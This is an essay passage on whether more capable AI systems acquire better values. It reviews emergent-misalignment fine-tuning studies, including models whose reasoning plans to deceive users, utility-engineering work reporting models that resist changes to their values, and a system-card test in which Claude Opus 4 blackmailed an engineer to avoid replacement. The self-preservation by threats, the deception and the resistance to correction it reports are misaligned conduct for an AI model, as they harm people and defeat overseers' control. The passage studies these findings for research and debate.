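Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same code, but altered the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a class on computer security. That copy changed little, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the earlier change. It seems to have mattered whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving someone.

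*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that this differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards, because the altered models may still refuse direct requests for harmful help. The paper also describes later work that produced the effect in three other model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, using examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

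In that later work, by Edward Turner and colleagues, up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, but 99% were coherent, meaning they made sense as answers to the question. In earlier work with insecure code and an open model, only 67% were coherent. So models can acquire bad values and still write clearly. But an answer can make sense without being well reasoned, so this is only modest evidence that the models kept all their other abilities.

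James Chua and colleagues tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They switched this reasoning off, trained the models on harmful examples, and then switched it back on. The models were still misaligned even when they could reason. Their written reasoning sometimes contained an open plan to deceive the user, and sometimes an innocent-sounding argument for dangerous advice.

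These experiments support Bostrom and Armstrong's view that a capable system can have bad aims if someone trains it to have them, though their opponents could perhaps have conceded this anyway. A model that learns to deceive programmers may also start to recommend tyranny, so its values don't seem to be separate items that can be changed one at a time. This may be because characters in human texts who cheat people in one way often harm them in others. The pattern gives some support to Heylighen's idea that language models absorb ordinary morality more or less as a package, but it also means that they can lose much of that morality at once.

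Models given harmful training don't always lose all of their moral concern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training partly predicted how it would do on that question afterward. So what the models were like beforehand seems to have influenced where they went wrong.

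### Coherent preferences in larger models

Petersen and Smith both hoped that coherence would lead an agent towards good values. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence on whether it does in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a number of people from a fatal illness, and asked language models of various sizes which of two they preferred. They tried to assign each outcome a utility that would explain the models' choices.

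Because models don't always choose in the same way, Mazeika and colleagues treated each utility as varying around an average. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, and likewise for y, then the probability that the model chooses x is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. The better the formula fits, the more the model's choices look as if they came from a single scale of value.

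The formula fitted larger and more capable models better. Their preferences were also less often cyclic, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, the chance of finding such a cycle was below 1%. Part of this improvement may only reflect better comprehension, since a small model that doesn't understand the question will give inconsistent answers whatever it values. Still, the larger models came closer to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory.

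The language models that Mazeika and colleagues studied had values their makers would not have chosen. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to be more opposed to future changes in their values, as Bostrom would expect of agents that protect their goals.

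The larger models' values also resembled one another more closely. This superficially matches Smith's 1994 prediction that good reasoners would come to want the same things. But the resemblance seems more likely to come from training on much the same texts than from the models discovering what is truly desirable, especially since few people would defend some of the preferences they shared.

Other researchers have questioned whether the models have these preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in the form of a question can alter what a model seems to value. When they allowed GPT-4o to give a neutral answer, much of its apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared. Similarly, a person forced to choose between two strangers' lives will pick one but may not think that life is worth more.

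This criticism weakens the claims about particular values more than the claim about coherence. Even if we set aside the ranking of nationalities, nothing in the study suggests that models acquired better values by becoming more coherent. We should expect this if, as the representation theorem implies, a coherent set of preferences can have almost any content. But even the largest of these models were far from ideal reasoners, so we can't infer that an ideally coherent machine would have no better values than they did.

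### Capable models that behave well or badly

Among the models that companies have released, the more capable ones tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements. Myers and Everett cite several studies that found this, including work by Kazuhiro Takemoto. They attribute the correlation largely to deliberate and expensive safety training, in which developers reward answers that people approve of and hire testers to look for bad ones. The companies with the most capable models generally also have the most to spend on such training. If Myers and Everett are right, the correlation reflects what developers were trying to achieve and could disappear if they stopped trying.

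Comparing models that differ in ability but have had no training aimed at their values would be more informative. This is difficult because even a model trained only to predict text has learned from text written by people with values. Such a model may also imitate a saint in one conversation and a murderer in the next, so it is unclear which values we should count as its own.

More capable AI models don't always behave better, even when their developers try hard to make them do so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), then the company's most capable model, describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails saying that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the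 emails said that the new system shared its values. Earlier Anthropic models resorted to blackmail less often.

Anthropic had designed the situation so that the model had to either blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it preferred to plead with the people in charge. But the test measured what the model did, which is usually better evidence of an agent's aims than its answers to a questionnaire. The killer could describe himself as a friend of humanity, and a model trained to give kind answers may give them regardless of how it later acts. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether models' choices in more open-ended situations matched their estimated utilities and found that they often did, but these choices were also hypothetical.

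Even behavior can mislead us about final values. A model may blackmail someone because it needs to keep running to finish a harmless task, or because it is continuing the story in line with the texts it learned from. Neither explanation requires the model to want anything bad for its own sake, as the killer does.
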